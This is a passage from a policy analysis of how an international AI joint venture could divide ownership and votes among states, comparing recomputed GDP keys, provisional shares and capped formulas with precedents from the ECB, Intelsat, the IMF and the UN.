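This happens only if the venture lets richer members pay in more than their present share. Even then, the others may have a pre-emptive right, as members of the International Development Association do. In the example, such a right would let the other three cancel A's gain by also paying 2% of GDP, but they would spend twice as much to keep the same shares.

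There is still a reasonable case for rewarding extra payments, because an AI venture may need a lot of money quickly and may not find it elsewhere. It would be hard to persuade A to pay 40% of the costs for 25% of the votes and profits. But under a contribution key, shares depend on willingness to pay as well as present economic weight, so a government that wants control can buy it before its economy has grown.

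### Taking shares from members that did nothing wrong

The main objection to recomputing shares is that it takes ownership from states that did nothing wrong, such as B in the worked example. Supporters reply that the treaty entitled B to a share set by the formula rather than a fixed percentage, and that B accepted that its share could fall as well as rise.

This reply is strongest when members could foresee roughly what the formula would do. The countries that founded the ECB could expect their shares to change by a percentage point or two. If AI made one economy grow several times faster than the rest, B could fairly say that it had accepted ordinary fluctuations, not the loss of most of its stake. B would still have signed the rule, but the rule would have been a much larger gamble than B had realised.

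A venture can soften the loss for states whose shares fall by having states whose shares rise pay them a transfer price. The ECB's *Decision (EU) 2023/2818 of the European Central Bank* (2023) requires such payments among euro area central banks, citing fairness and the protection of legitimate expectations. Each bank's payment is calculated by multiplying the ECB's accumulated reserves, minus losses, by the change in that bank's percentage share. If losses exceeded reserves, banks whose shares fell would pay those whose shares rose, because a bank with a larger share would be taking on more of the losses.

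The central banks also pay or are paid for changes in their claims to the foreign reserves they have transferred to the ECB. In January 2024 Ireland paid about €200 million for its larger claim, and Italy received €356 million for giving up part of its claim. So members whose shares fall are paid for what they had built up, even though they agreed to a rule and not to a percentage.

The price matters more for an AI venture, because most of its value may lie in profits it has yet to earn. Suppose its accounts show $100 billion in net assets, but investors would pay $1 trillion for the whole venture. When D's share falls from 7% to 4.3%, the ECB's method would give it $2.7 billion for a stake worth $27 billion. Paying the full value would solve this, but if members can't sell their shares, there is no market price. They would have to estimate one, and members with rising shares would want a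 lower estimate than members with falling shares.

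## The case for provisional shares that must be renegotiated

An AI venture would be hardest to value in its first years, before anyone knows how it will make money. Choosing a formula for dividing ownership is hard for the same reason. Recomputation puts new GDP figures into the old formula, even if GDP is no longer the right thing to count. After transformative AI, a state's importance might depend more on its computing power, energy supply or chip factories.

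Members could instead agree quickly on shares that expire, and commit to negotiating new ones by a set date or after a set event. The first shares would only need to be good enough to start work, so members could begin before settling the permanent key. Governments could also concede more at the start, because a bad percentage would reduce their profits and votes for a few years rather than permanently.

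### The expiry clause in Forethought's draft treaty

Forethought wants an international project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, although this comes last in its list of aims, which is ordered roughly by importance. Its draft treaty requires members to make "definitive arrangements" within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

If necessary, an expert committee decides when AGI has arrived. The draft doesn't specify who appoints this committee, but the appointment isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably make it alone and influence when the five years begin.

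Five years may also be too long. Forethought considers a scenario in which American leaders take seriously the possibility of an economy that doubles every year. Such an economy would grow 32-fold in five years, so the members might not negotiate new shares until most of the shift in power has happened.

The clause also weakens the promise to countries that stay out of frontier development in return for equity. When their equity came up for renegotiation, they would have no frontier programme to bargain with and no vote in the venture.

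### Intelsat's interim terms

Forethought based its proposal largely on Intelsat, whose members worked under provisional terms for eight and a half years. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how this came about. In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. It wanted a quick success and more influence in developing countries. It also wanted to stop AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, from building a system that served mainly rich countries.

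In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with a few directors appointed by the president, to build a global communications satellite system with other nations. Two years later the United States, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement.

The quotas in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gave COMSAT, which represented the United States, 61% of the votes. (Forethought gives 60.1%, but the quotas add up to 100% only with 61%.) New members could take at most 17% between them, and existing members' quotas would shrink in proportion. The American quota could therefore never fall below about 50.6% (83% of 61%).

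Despite this majority, the United States needed the support of partners with at least 12.5% of the votes on 14 kinds of important decision, including the budget and the type of satellite. If members hadn't agreed after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. European members could delay such a decision, but they couldn't block it if those three sided with the United States.

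The negotiators set the quotas mainly from forecasts of 1968 long-distance telephone traffic. By October 1967, American officials expected a "substantial imbalance" between quotas and actual use, according to a proposal in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*. The forecasts left out most uses other than telephone calls and couldn't adequately cover services that satellites made possible for the first time. This supports the argument for provisional shares, since the founders of an AI venture would have to forecast much more than telephone traffic.

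Intelsat's members also agreed on a procedure for replacing the interim terms. A committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the American government had to convene a conference within three months of the report. The members hoped to have new terms in force by January 1970, and the old terms would continue until the new ones took effect.

They also required any permanent agreement to protect members' existing investments, remain open to every state in the International Telecommunication Union, and give all parties a chance to contribute to general policy. Forethought's draft has no similar requirements. It expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments would probably want to know that their equity would survive the renegotiation before paying for a run that large.

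The promise of later talks was mostly a concession to European governments. Everyone expected America's technological lead to shrink, which would improve Europe's bargaining position. The United States accepted less influence later in return for a quick agreement and control over the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite. It also tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

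### How the United States came to accept 40% of the votes

In October 1967, the United States proposed that COMSAT remain the manager, but offered to limit any member to 50% of the votes and to require a two-thirds majority for all substantive decisions. The two-thirds rule would have preserved an American veto for years, because the United States expected to hold more than a third of the votes. A year later, a group of European countries replied that the three largest members together should not be able to impose or block a decision.

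Doyle and Miller (1968), in *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, advised the American side that a permanent veto was "not obtainable". They suggested that the United States might trade it for a promise that COMSAT would remain manager for some years. They also preferred barring vetoes by one or two members to cutting American votes, because the United States could almost always find a couple of allies.

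The conference opened in February 1969. In *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985), the diplomat who later chaired both the American delegation and the conference recalled that the delegation's first chairman had expected to finish in one meeting. The talks took 27 months, and Intelsat grew from 69 members to 79 in that time. A compromise package from Japan and Australia produced a breakthrough in 1970, and the delegates agreed on a text in May 1971. The new terms took effect in February 1973, three years later than planned.

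Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), no board member could cast more than 40% of the votes. The other members divided any excess equally. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four members with two-thirds of the votes or all but three members, however few votes they had. The United States therefore needed at least three allies to block a decision, one more than under the rule that Doyle and Miller had been willing to accept. COMSAT kept technical management for six more years and then had to hand it over to Intelsat's own director general.

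The 40% limit applied to votes, not ownership. Ownership followed each member's use of the satellites, so the American share also fell as more countries joined and used the system. By October 1996 COMSAT held 19% of both the investment and the board's votes, according to GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996). It was still the largest investor among 139 members. Its share could also rise, as Aviation Week reported in *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%*. Renegotiation explains the fall to 40% of the votes, but most of the later fall came from changes in use.

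The United States could have kept its majority by letting the talks fail, because the old terms would have continued. It gave way partly because it had already made the early decisions it cared about most. It also wanted other countries' goodwill, since Intelsat was partly a campaign for influence and a global system needed ground stations abroad. Doyle and Miller reported a view that insisting on a veto would alienate European and Latin American members.

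The Americans also got the six-year contract in return, an exchange close to the one Doyle and Miller had suggested. Washburn thought COMSAT's managers accepted the change because they could see that membership would keep growing and a more international organisation was inevitable.

In any case, a member that refused to sign might not have been able to preserve the old arrangement. A draft American paper that English (1969) circulated in *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II* concluded that new terms could replace the old ones without every existing member joining, as long as any member that stayed out received a fair financial settlement.

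### When the leader's bargaining power grows

Renegotiation worked well for Intelsat's weaker members because they expected to become stronger. In an AI venture, the leader might instead pull further ahead. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained how an expected shift in power can prevent a deal that would benefit everyone. A rising state can promise to treat others well later, but nothing forces it to keep the promise once it is strong enough to break it. States that expect to become weaker may prefer to fight before that happens.

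Fearon called this a commitment problem. Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power make it especially serious. Both wrote about war, but members of a joint venture could face the same problem.

Suppose a venture produces 100 for its leader and the other members to divide. Each side has an outside option, meaning what it would get if the venture ended. At first, these options are worth 10 to the leader and 10 to the others together. The venture therefore creates a surplus of 80. If the two sides split it evenly, each gets its own 10 plus 40, or 50.

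Several years later, the leader could earn 60 alone, while the others could still earn only 10. The surplus is now 30, so an even split gives the leader 60 plus 15, or 75, and leaves the others with 25. In general,

leader's share = (100 + leader's outside option − others' outside option) ÷ 2.

The venture still produces 100 and the leader has broken no agreement, but the others have lost half their share. An expiry clause gives the leader a scheduled chance to demand this change.

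The leader could try to compensate the others in advance. Suppose the venture pays out 100 in every period, and the others can expect 50 in the first period and 25 in each later one. If the leader gave them its entire first payout, they would gain an extra 50, which would cover their losses for only two later periods. If the venture lasts longer and the others can stop the leader from becoming independent without losing much themselves, they would do better to stop it.

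Forethought lists several ways America's partners could try to do this. They could refuse to sell it chips or the machines that make them, stop their citizens from working on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI products, or build a rival programme. Some states might threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Forethought presents these as ways to push the United States into a joint project, but states that expected to lose the second negotiation could use the same threats to keep the leader dependent on them. Provisional terms could therefore make cooperation harder, though they are mainly meant to make it easier.

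### Does AI resemble satellites?

In 1964 the weaker members wanted a second negotiation because they could expect to gain bargaining power over time. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they didn't have the technology. By the mid-1970s France and Germany had a communications satellite in orbit, although they had needed an American rocket to launch it. Europe had its own launcher by 1979.

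Provisional shares favour whichever side expects to gain bargaining power. In AI, that could be the leading country, because a country with the best models can use them to develop better ones. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance grows. The United States might sign provisional terms only because it expected to demand more when they were renegotiated. Its partners would then be better off insisting on permanent terms at the founding.

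The United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories can't currently replace, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips. But Forethought points out that this dependence could end if the United States built its own industry or acquired enough chips to develop AGI. In that case, the allies would have much less bargaining power when the provisional terms expired than when they signed them.

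AI might still spread as satellite technology did. If other countries could copy new models quickly and cheaply, the leader would gain little from leaving, and its partners could win better terms in a second negotiation. Because nobody can be sure which way power will shift, each side may expect to be stronger later, which makes provisional terms easier to sign. But if both sides expect this, at least one will be disappointed, and the later talks are more likely to fail.

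Intelsat's timetable would be a serious problem for an AI venture. Its members took four years after the conference opened to bring new terms into force. An economy that doubled every year would grow 16-fold in that time. If the leader gained bargaining power every month, it would also have a reason to prolong the talks.

Members of an AI venture could also win or lose more. Forethought cites estimates of about $23 billion for the satellite communications market and more than $600 billion for AI, and it also expects AGI to matter more for military power. Very large profits could make agreement easier, but they wouldn't compensate a government for losing its say over a military technology. They would also increase what the leader could gain by leaving.

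### What happens if the talks fail

A deadline doesn't force members to agree, so a provisional treaty needs default terms in case they fail to. Forethought's draft has none. If the old terms continued, the United States could use its 52% to block any amendment, since amendments need two-thirds, and so keep that share indefinitely. If the old terms lapsed, the members would have to decide who owned the models while half the venture's computing power was on American territory.

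**Old shares continue.** This was Intelsat's default, and it could protect the weaker members of an AI venture fairly well. In the example, the leader would still receive 50 during the talks, so it would gain nothing by delaying. It could threaten to leave for 60, but the others could keep it in the venture by offering just over 60. That would leave the others with nearly 40, compared with 25 if the venture ended when talks failed.

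This calculation uses a standard result from bargaining theory, that a threat to leave matters only if leaving is worth more than staying on the existing terms. The table shows the shares for different outside options, with the others' option fixed at 10.

| Leader's outside option | Leader–others split if failed talks end the venture | Leader–others split if old shares continue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50–50 | 50–50 |
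| 30 | 60–40 | 50–50 |
| 60 | 75–25 | 60–40 |
| 80 | 85–15 | 80–20 |

The protection weakens as the leader's outside option improves. It also fails if the leader convinces the others that it will leave unless it gets much more than 60. Kill switches and divided model weights would help by reducing what the leader could take if it left. If these measures cut the leader's outside option from 60 to 30, the others would keep 50 instead of 40.

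If the old shares continue after talks miss their deadline, the side that has lost bargaining power since the founding benefits. At Intelsat in 1969 this was probably the United States, which still held a majority. An AI venture might therefore let profit shares continue after the deadline but automatically reduce the largest member's votes, so that it could not keep control just by refusing to agree.

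**Equal shares.** A default of equal shares would give the leader a strong reason to reach an agreement. In Forethought's plan, however, dividing the founders' combined 67% equally would cut the United States' share from 52% to about 7.4%. The United States would probably refuse to sign such a treaty, or leave before the default took effect. Small members would have a reason to make the talks fail. In the four-member example, failure would raise the share of D, the low-income group, from 7% to 25%.

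An independent arbitration tribunal could set new shares without rewarding the side that delayed the talks. Intelsat's founders also planned for a tribunal, but only to settle legal disputes under their existing agreement. A tribunal that set new shares would need a standard of fairness, which members might find as hard to agree on as the shares themselves. The members could make the tribunal's task easier by having each side submit a proposal and requiring the tribunal to choose one. This would encourage moderate proposals, since the tribunal would probably reject an extreme one.

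Even with arbitration, the leader could still leave, and in the example it would have no financial reason to accept an award of less than 60. If the weaker members expect the leader to pull ahead, they should probably use their bargaining power at the founding to secure a good default and limit what the leader can take if it leaves. An extra percentage point of provisional equity would be worth less to them, because they could lose it in the next negotiation.

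## The case for recomputing within limits

Weaker members could also use their bargaining power at the founding to write limits into the ownership key. Shares would still follow the world economy, but the limits would stop any share from growing too large, falling too low or changing too fast.

B, the other rich states in the worked example, complained that plain recomputation was a much larger gamble than it had realised. Limits would answer that complaint by letting each member calculate its worst case before signing. If no share can move by more than two percentage points at each five-yearly review, B knows that its 35% can't fall below 31% in ten years, however fast A grows. Unlike fixed shares, limited recomputation lets a fast-growing poor country gain ownership. It also avoids a second negotiation in which the leader might be much stronger.

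Founders should in principle find limits easier to agree on than percentages, because nobody knows for certain which state a limit will restrain. However, the United States would probably expect a ceiling to restrain its own share.

### Ceilings and limits on each change

Under a plain GDP key, A's share rises from 25% to 42% in ten years. With a 30% ceiling, it reaches 30% during the fourth year and stays there. The ceiling affects only A here, because B, C and D are groups of states, and no single state in them would come near 30%. By year ten, A's share would be 12 percentage points lower than under the plain key, and the treaty has to specify who gets those points.

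| How members share A's excess | B, year 10 | C, year 10 | D, year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling, so no excess | 31.4% | 22.3% | 4.3% |
| In proportion to GDP | 37.9% | 26.9% | 5.2% |
| Equally | 35.4% | 26.3% | 8.3% |
| In proportion to population | 32.6% | 28.0% | 9.4% |

If the other members divide the excess in proportion to GDP, B gets more than its founding 35%, even though its share of the world economy has shrunk. A clause meant to restrain the richest member then mostly benefits the next richest. D, the low-income group, still ends up below its founding 7%, but it does much better if the members divide the excess in proportion to population.

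The exact ceiling matters most for votes. Under a two-thirds rule, a 30% ceiling prevents A from gaining a veto in the sixth year, but a 35% ceiling does not.

In a small venture, a low ceiling can also prevent recalculation from changing any shares. If the 30% limit applied to each of the four members individually, A, B and C would each hold 30% and D would hold 10%, both at founding and in year ten.

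Limiting the change at each review slows shifts in ownership without capping their eventual size. With reviews in years five and ten and a maximum change of two points each time, A moves from 25% to 27% and then to 29%, while C keeps 29% instead of falling to 22.3%. The limit does little for D, which could lose four of its seven points in ten years without breaking it, and in the example falls to 5.1%. To protect small states, members would need to set the limit as a percentage of each existing share.

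From 1986 to 1998, the UN used a "scheme of limits" to restrict large increases and decreases in the percentages that divide its budget, according to the *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024). The General Assembly then phased it out because it was complex and created distortions of its own. Because the percentages must add up to 100, limiting one state's increase means charging other states more. The committee that advises the Assembly rejected any return to the scheme in 2024 and again in June 2025, according to the UN's *Committee on Contributions* page. Even so, one of the 2026 Diriyah principles on IMF reform is to avoid excessive change.

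### Compression and the IMF's formula

The best-known example of compression is at the IMF, which lends to countries in financial trouble. Each member has a quota that determines what it pays in, how much it can borrow and most of its votes. Since 2008 the IMF has used this formula as a guide when members negotiate quotas:

calculated share = (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95, rescaled so that all shares add up to 100%.

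Each variable is the member's share of the total for all members. GDP is a three-year average that gives 60% weight to GDP at market exchange rates and 40% to GDP adjusted for purchasing power. Openness measures payments to and from other countries, variability measures how much receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are official holdings of assets such as foreign currency and gold.

The exponent of 0.95 compresses the calculated shares, lowering those of the eight largest members and raising everyone else's (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, *A Challenging Imperative*, 2025). It has little effect in the worked example, where A still gets 41.3% in year ten. An exponent of 0.5, which means taking the square root of every share before rescaling, gives A 34.3%.

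Compression reduces the ratios between members' shares. A's economy grows from 3.6 to 9.8 times the size of D's, but with an exponent of 0.5, A's share rises only from 1.9 to 3.1 times D's. A's share can keep rising as long as its economy grows faster than the others, but each further gain in GDP adds less ownership.

The result depends heavily on the number of members. If B, C and D each consisted of ten equal states with separate shares, an exponent of 0.5 would give A only 14% in year ten, and even an exponent of 0.95 would reduce A's share to 38.5%. Founders would therefore need some idea of who was going to join when they chose the exponent.

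The partners could also choose the exponent to produce the shares they wanted. Colodenco and her co-authors calculate that strict use of the current IMF formula would cut American voting power to 13.99%, below the 15% needed to block the IMF's biggest decisions, and raise China's from 6.08% to 13.84%. They compare 17 alternative formulas and keep only those that preserve the American and European vetoes without giving China one. The two they recommend use exponents of 0.903 and 0.905, which compress the differences between countries' shares more strongly, and they acknowledge that they chose stronger compression partly to keep China below the veto threshold. This may well be the only kind of reform that could pass, but an exponent chosen this way is no more neutral than a negotiated percentage.

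The formula's other variables show the risk of basing a key on more than GDP. Openness accounts for about 70% of Luxembourg's calculated share and GDP for only 5%, because so much money passes through the country. An AI venture that counted data traffic or licensing income could easily give larger shares to countries that data or money merely passes through.

### Floors, basic votes and population

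Protecting a small member's share takes very little from the large members. Suppose the treaty guarantees D its founding 7%, and the others give up the difference in proportion to their shares. A's share in year ten falls from 42% to 40.8%, and B and C each lose less than a point. The IMF did something similar when it redistributed quotas in 2010. The G20's *IMF Quota Share Realignment* (2024) describes how members allocated 60% of the new quotas by the formula and 40% by special rules, which protected the shares of the poorest members and limited some other countries' losses.

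Basic votes set a minimum for voting power only. The IMF divides 5.502% of all votes equally among its members and allocates the rest by quota. If the four members in the example did this, A would have 41.1% of the votes in year ten and D 5.4%. The poor group gains more if it contains many states. If D stood for 40 of 100 members, it would have 6.3% of the votes.

Founders need to express basic votes as a percentage of the total. The IMF originally gave each member a fixed number of basic votes, which together made up 11.3% of all votes. New members raised that share to about 16% in the late 1950s, but later quota increases added so many other votes that it had fallen to 2% before the 2008 reform.

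A population component protects large poor countries as basic votes protect small ones. If population had a weight of 20% and GDP 80%, A's share would start at 21% and reach 34.6%. It would rise by 13.6 points instead of 17, though A would gain almost as much as before in proportion to its starting share. The European Central Bank's key goes further, giving population half the weight. By contrast, the G20 notes that proposals to add population at the IMF have never had enough support even for a technical study.

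### Averaging and suspending the key

The UN averages income over three years and over six, calculates a full scale for each period, and then takes the mean of the two. The 2025 scale used data only up to 2022. On the same timetable, the shares for year ten of the example would be based on GDP from years two to seven, and A would hold 33.8%, roughly its actual share four and a half years earlier.

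Like the European Central Bank's use of old data, this delays drift without limiting it. If A keeps growing faster than the others, its share reaches the same level a few years later.

Members may argue about the averaging period as much as about the formula. UN statisticians told the committee that the choice of period affected the results more than any other element, and that no period was technically better than another. Some committee members wanted a long period for stability, while others wanted a short one so that a country hit by war or disaster would get relief sooner.

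Very fast growth also weakens the protection. The UN adds up several years of income before it calculates shares, so a fast-growing economy's latest years count for more. If A doubled every year, the last of the six years would make up just over half of its total. An AI venture could avoid this by calculating each year's shares separately and then averaging the percentages.

A more drastic clause would suspend recomputation when growth rates diverge sharply, so the venture would recompute ownership only when doing so would barely change the shares. Suppose the trigger is a gap of more than five percentage points a year between the fastest-growing member and the slowest. In the example the gap is 11 points from the start, so the shares never change and A stays at 25%.

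The suspension would also need a way to end. If growth rates converged again after ten years and the members restarted the key, A would jump from 25% to 42% at a single review. Members near the threshold would also have a reason to adjust their statistics, since a slow-growing state could trigger the suspension by reporting slightly less growth. The closest UN rule works in the opposite direction, letting the General Assembly revise the scale before the normal three-year minimum if relative capacity to pay has clearly changed a lot. A trigger makes more sense as a one-review pause for negotiation than as a permanent protection.

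### The UN scale of assessments

The UN combines more of these limits than any other body described here. Its scale of assessments determines what percentage of the regular budget each state pays, and the main elements have stayed the same since 2001. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets the rates for 2025 to 2027, which the UN calculates in several steps:

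1. It takes each state's gross national income (GNI), which is GDP plus income from abroad minus income paid abroad, and converts it into dollars, usually at market exchange rates.
2. It deducts 12.5% of the external debt of countries below the World Bank's high-income threshold.
3. It reduces the share of any state whose income per head is below the world average, and charges the difference to states above the average.
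4. It raises any share below 0.001% to that floor, and limits the least developed countries to 0.01% each.
5. It limits every state to 22%, and charges the excess to most of the others in proportion to their shares.

The third step moves the most money. It cuts a state's share by 80% of the percentage by which its income per head falls below the average. India's income per head is about $2,070, which is 82% below the average of about $11,700, so its share is cut by 66%. India has 3.15% of world income, and the cut leaves it paying about 1.1% of the budget, close to its final rate of 1.106%.

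At its present level, the ceiling has only ever helped the United States, which has 25% of world income and pays 22% of the budget. This shifts about 3.3% of the budget onto other states. The United States is also exempt from paying for the low-income reductions. The ceiling fell in stages from 39.89% in 1946 to 25% in 1974 and 22% in 2001, so if a treaty includes a ceiling, members will have to renegotiate that as well.

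A clause with a sharp threshold can exaggerate drift, as China's rate shows. Between the last two scales, China's share of world income rose from 16.7% to 18.4%, while its rate rose from 15.254% to 20.004%, a proportional increase about three times as large. China's income per head had passed the world average in the three-year data but not in the six-year data. In the three-year half of the calculation, China therefore lost its reduction and began to pay for other countries' reductions, which adds about 14% to a state's bill. Before 1979 all members shared the cost of reductions, so the step at the threshold was smaller. The committee has considered returning to a similar arrangement.

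These clauses all divide costs. In an AI venture they would divide ownership, which states want, so their effects would be reversed. The 22% ceiling saves the United States money at the UN, but a ceiling on ownership would reduce the leading country's profits or votes. Bangladesh has 0.46% of world income but pays 0.01% of the UN budget because of the limit for the least developed countries. The same limit on ownership would leave it with about a fiftieth of the share it would otherwise get based on its economy.

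The UN's low-income adjustment would do similar damage. If the members added it unchanged to the GDP key in the worked example, A's share in year ten would rise to 48.9% and D's would fall to 1.2%. The members would have to reverse it, adding to poor members' shares what the UN subtracts and taking it from rich members' shares. A would then hold 35.1% and D 7.4%. A venture could use the UN's version for costs and the reversed one for profits, but rich members would notice that they were paying a larger share of the costs than they received of the profits.

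The income threshold would also need attention. The UN compares each state with the world average, so a boom in one country makes the others count as poorer. In the example, C's income per head grows by 63% in ten years but falls from 73% of the members' average to 50%, and C's adjustment nearly doubles as a fraction of its share. A relative threshold would thus correct for drift automatically. The committee has also discussed a threshold fixed in real terms, which would do the opposite after transformative AI, because most countries might soon grow past it.

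The table shows what each clause does to the leader and to the low-income group when members add it, alone, to a GDP key.

| Clause | A, year 0 | A, year 10 | D, year 0 | D, year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 42.0% | 7.0% | 4.3% |
| 30% ceiling on A, excess shared by GDP | 25.0% | 30.0% | 7.0% | 5.2% |
| Two points per five-yearly review | 25.0% | 29.0% | 7.0% | 5.1% |
| Exponent of 0.95 | 25.1% | 41.3% | 7.5% | 4.7% |
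| Exponent of 0.5 | 25.9% | 34.3% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| 7% floor for D | 25.0% | 40.8% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Basic votes of 5.5% (votes only) | 25.0% | 41.1% | 8.0% | 5.4% |
| 20% weight on population | 21.0% | 34.6% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| UN averaging and delay | 25.0% | 33.8% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Low-income adjustment, reversed | 20.1% | 35.1% | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| Suspension when growth diverges | 25.0% | 25.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

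Only the floor and the suspension stop D's share from falling. The exponent of 0.5, the population weight and the reversed income adjustment help D mainly by giving it a larger initial share.

Clauses can also conflict. Most UN members above the income threshold now pay roughly 30% more than their share of world income, and some committee members have proposed an overall limit of 20% or 30% above that share. Suppose the AI venture held A at 30% and also barred everyone else from holding more than 1.2 times their share of GDP. In year ten, the two rules would allocate only 99.6% of the venture. A treaty with several limits needs to state which one to relax when they conflict.

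The long life of the UN scale suggests that governments can accept a complicated set of limits and leave it alone for decades. But the sums at the UN are small. The regular budget for 2024 was about $3.2 billion, so the 3.3 percentage points that the ceiling moves are worth about $100 million a year. In a venture that spent $1 trillion on a training run, as Forethought expects, the same 3.3 points would be worth $33 billion.

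### Slow lock-in

Critics can reply that limits only delay the representation gap that fixed shares produce. With a 30% ceiling, A's gap is 12 points in year ten. If the growth rates continued for another decade, A would have 61% of the members' GDP and still own 30% of the venture.

Limits on each change are worse in this respect, because they make shares lag far behind a large economic shift. In year ten A holds 29%, while the key would give it 42%. Even if all four economies grew at the same rate from then on, A would need seven more reviews, or 35 years, to reach its calculated share. The same limit would also slow the rise in a poor country's share as its economy caught up. If A and D swapped growth rates, D would hold 11% in year ten, instead of the 14.5% it would get under the plain GDP key, with or without a 30% ceiling.

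Defenders can answer that some of this gap is intended, because they want the leader to own less than its share of GDP would give it, and a ceiling does that without restraining anyone else. They could also soften the ceiling by counting each percentage point of a member's GDP share above 30% as half a point. A would then hold 36% in year ten and about 45% in year twenty, so it would keep gaining from growth but still lack a majority with well over half of the members' GDP.

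### A leader that leaves or stops paying

A ceiling does little good if the leader leaves the venture on reaching it. Even recomputing shares without a ceiling might not be enough to keep A in, and the ceiling cuts the stake A would otherwise have by more than a quarter.

The UN's finances suggest that a formula can do little about this. In July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), the UN controller expected the United States to end the year about $1.8 billion in arrears unless it made new payments. The UN then had enough cash for its regular budget only until the end of August. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* reports that the Secretary-General attributes the shortage to late and missing payments, particularly from the United States. The ceiling lowers the American bill, so it can't be the grievance.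 If the largest member falls behind even when a limit favours it, a limit that works against it probably won't keep it paying either.

The members could reduce the risk by applying the ceiling only to votes, as Intelsat did. A would then collect 42% of the profits but cast 30% of the votes. If A cared more about control than money, physical safeguards such as divided model weights would matter more than the level of the ceiling.

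Applying the ceiling to costs as well would give A something in return. A would pay 30% of the costs despite having 42% of the members' GDP, and the others would pay about a fifth more than their shares of GDP would require. In the years before the venture made a profit, A might even prefer to be capped.

### States that split

Compression lets a state gain weight by joining as several members. If a state divides into *n* equal parts, its combined weight before rescaling is multiplied by *n*^(1 − *k*), where *k* is the exponent. Splitting in two adds 3.5% with the IMF's exponent of 0.95 and 41% with an exponent of 0.5.

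Splitting into two equal members would undo the clause for A. With an exponent of 0.5, A holds 34.3% in year ten as one member but would hold 42.5% as two, slightly more than under a GDP key with no compression. Basic votes also create an incentive to split, as does a 30% ceiling, since each half of A would be well below it. States that merged would hold a smaller combined share than they did separately.

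A government could try to gain votes by seeking separate membership for a territory or a state-owned company, much as the Soviet Union obtained separate UN seats for Ukraine and Belarus in 1945. The treaty could prevent this by treating members under common control as one when it applies the key. It would then need a test of control, and the European Union would be a hard case because its member states are separate countries but act as one in some organisations, including ITER.

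## How far AI-driven growth could move a key

Members need ceilings, triggers or expiry dates only if economic growth would otherwise move their shares a long way. Estimates of how far it would move them range widely, from about a tenth of a percentage point on a 25% share after ten years of AI to a rise that could eventually take that share past 70%.

A GDP key moves only when some members grow faster than others. Forecasts of world growth are therefore little help unless they also show where the growth will happen.

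### Models in which AI adds a little to growth

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, used the IMF's model of the world economy to estimate what AI would add to each region's output over ten years. They started by assuming a rise in productivity, meaning the output an economy gets from the same labour and capital, and scaled it for each region:

productivity gain = benchmark gain × (exposure × preparedness) ÷ (benchmark exposure × benchmark preparedness) × access.

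Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that AI could heavily affect, about 60% in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access equals one if a region can freely obtain AI chips, data and other technology.

In the high-productivity case, American productivity rises by 4.3% over the decade. Companies respond by investing more, which raises output further. The last column of the table shows the results as changes in a GDP key that covers the whole world.

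| Region | Share of world GDP | Extra output after ten years | Change in share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.1% | 5.4% | +0.29 |
| Other advanced economies outside Europe | 17.4% | 4.7% | +0.08 |
| EU and Switzerland | 18.2% | 4.4% | +0.03 |
| China | 16.8% | 3.5% | −0.11 |
| Low-income countries | 1.5% | 2.7% | −0.02 |

(Other emerging and developing economies make up the rest.)

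The United States gains twice as much output as low-income countries, but its share rises by less than a third of a percentage point. In the low-productivity case, it rises by about a tenth of a point. In another scenario, Cerutti and colleagues assume that limited access halves the productivity gains of low-income countries and of every emerging economy except China. The American share still rises by only about a third of a point.

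At market exchange rates, the United States might not gain any ownership. In the model, AI lowers the price of services that Americans mostly sell to each other, such as education and healthcare, and the dollar weakens in real terms. If the dollar fell by about 1.5% against other currencies, that would cancel the rise in the American share.

The effects are small largely because of the productivity assumption, which economists disagree about. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by only about 0.7% in ten years, because he thinks it will profitably take over less than 5% of tasks. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the share of tasks at 30% and get a median gain of 6.8%, with a range up to 12.4%. If American productivity rose by 12.4% and every region's output gain grew in proportion, the American share would rise by only about 0.8 percentage points.

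Aghion and Bunel took their cost-saving figures from experiments published in 2023, and today's models can do far more. The IMF model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research or builds machines that do more of the work, so growth never accelerates in the model. It may also understate China's gains, because it measures exposure to AI by jobs, and factories full of robots could benefit more than their number of workers suggests.

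In *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Bank for International Settlements, looked for AI's effects in actual growth figures for 16 industries in 56 economies between 2022 and 2023. Industries that can use AI heavily, such as finance and education, grew faster in countries that were better prepared for it. In countries one standard deviation better prepared, the growth gap between an industry that can use AI heavily and one that barely can was about two percentage points wider.

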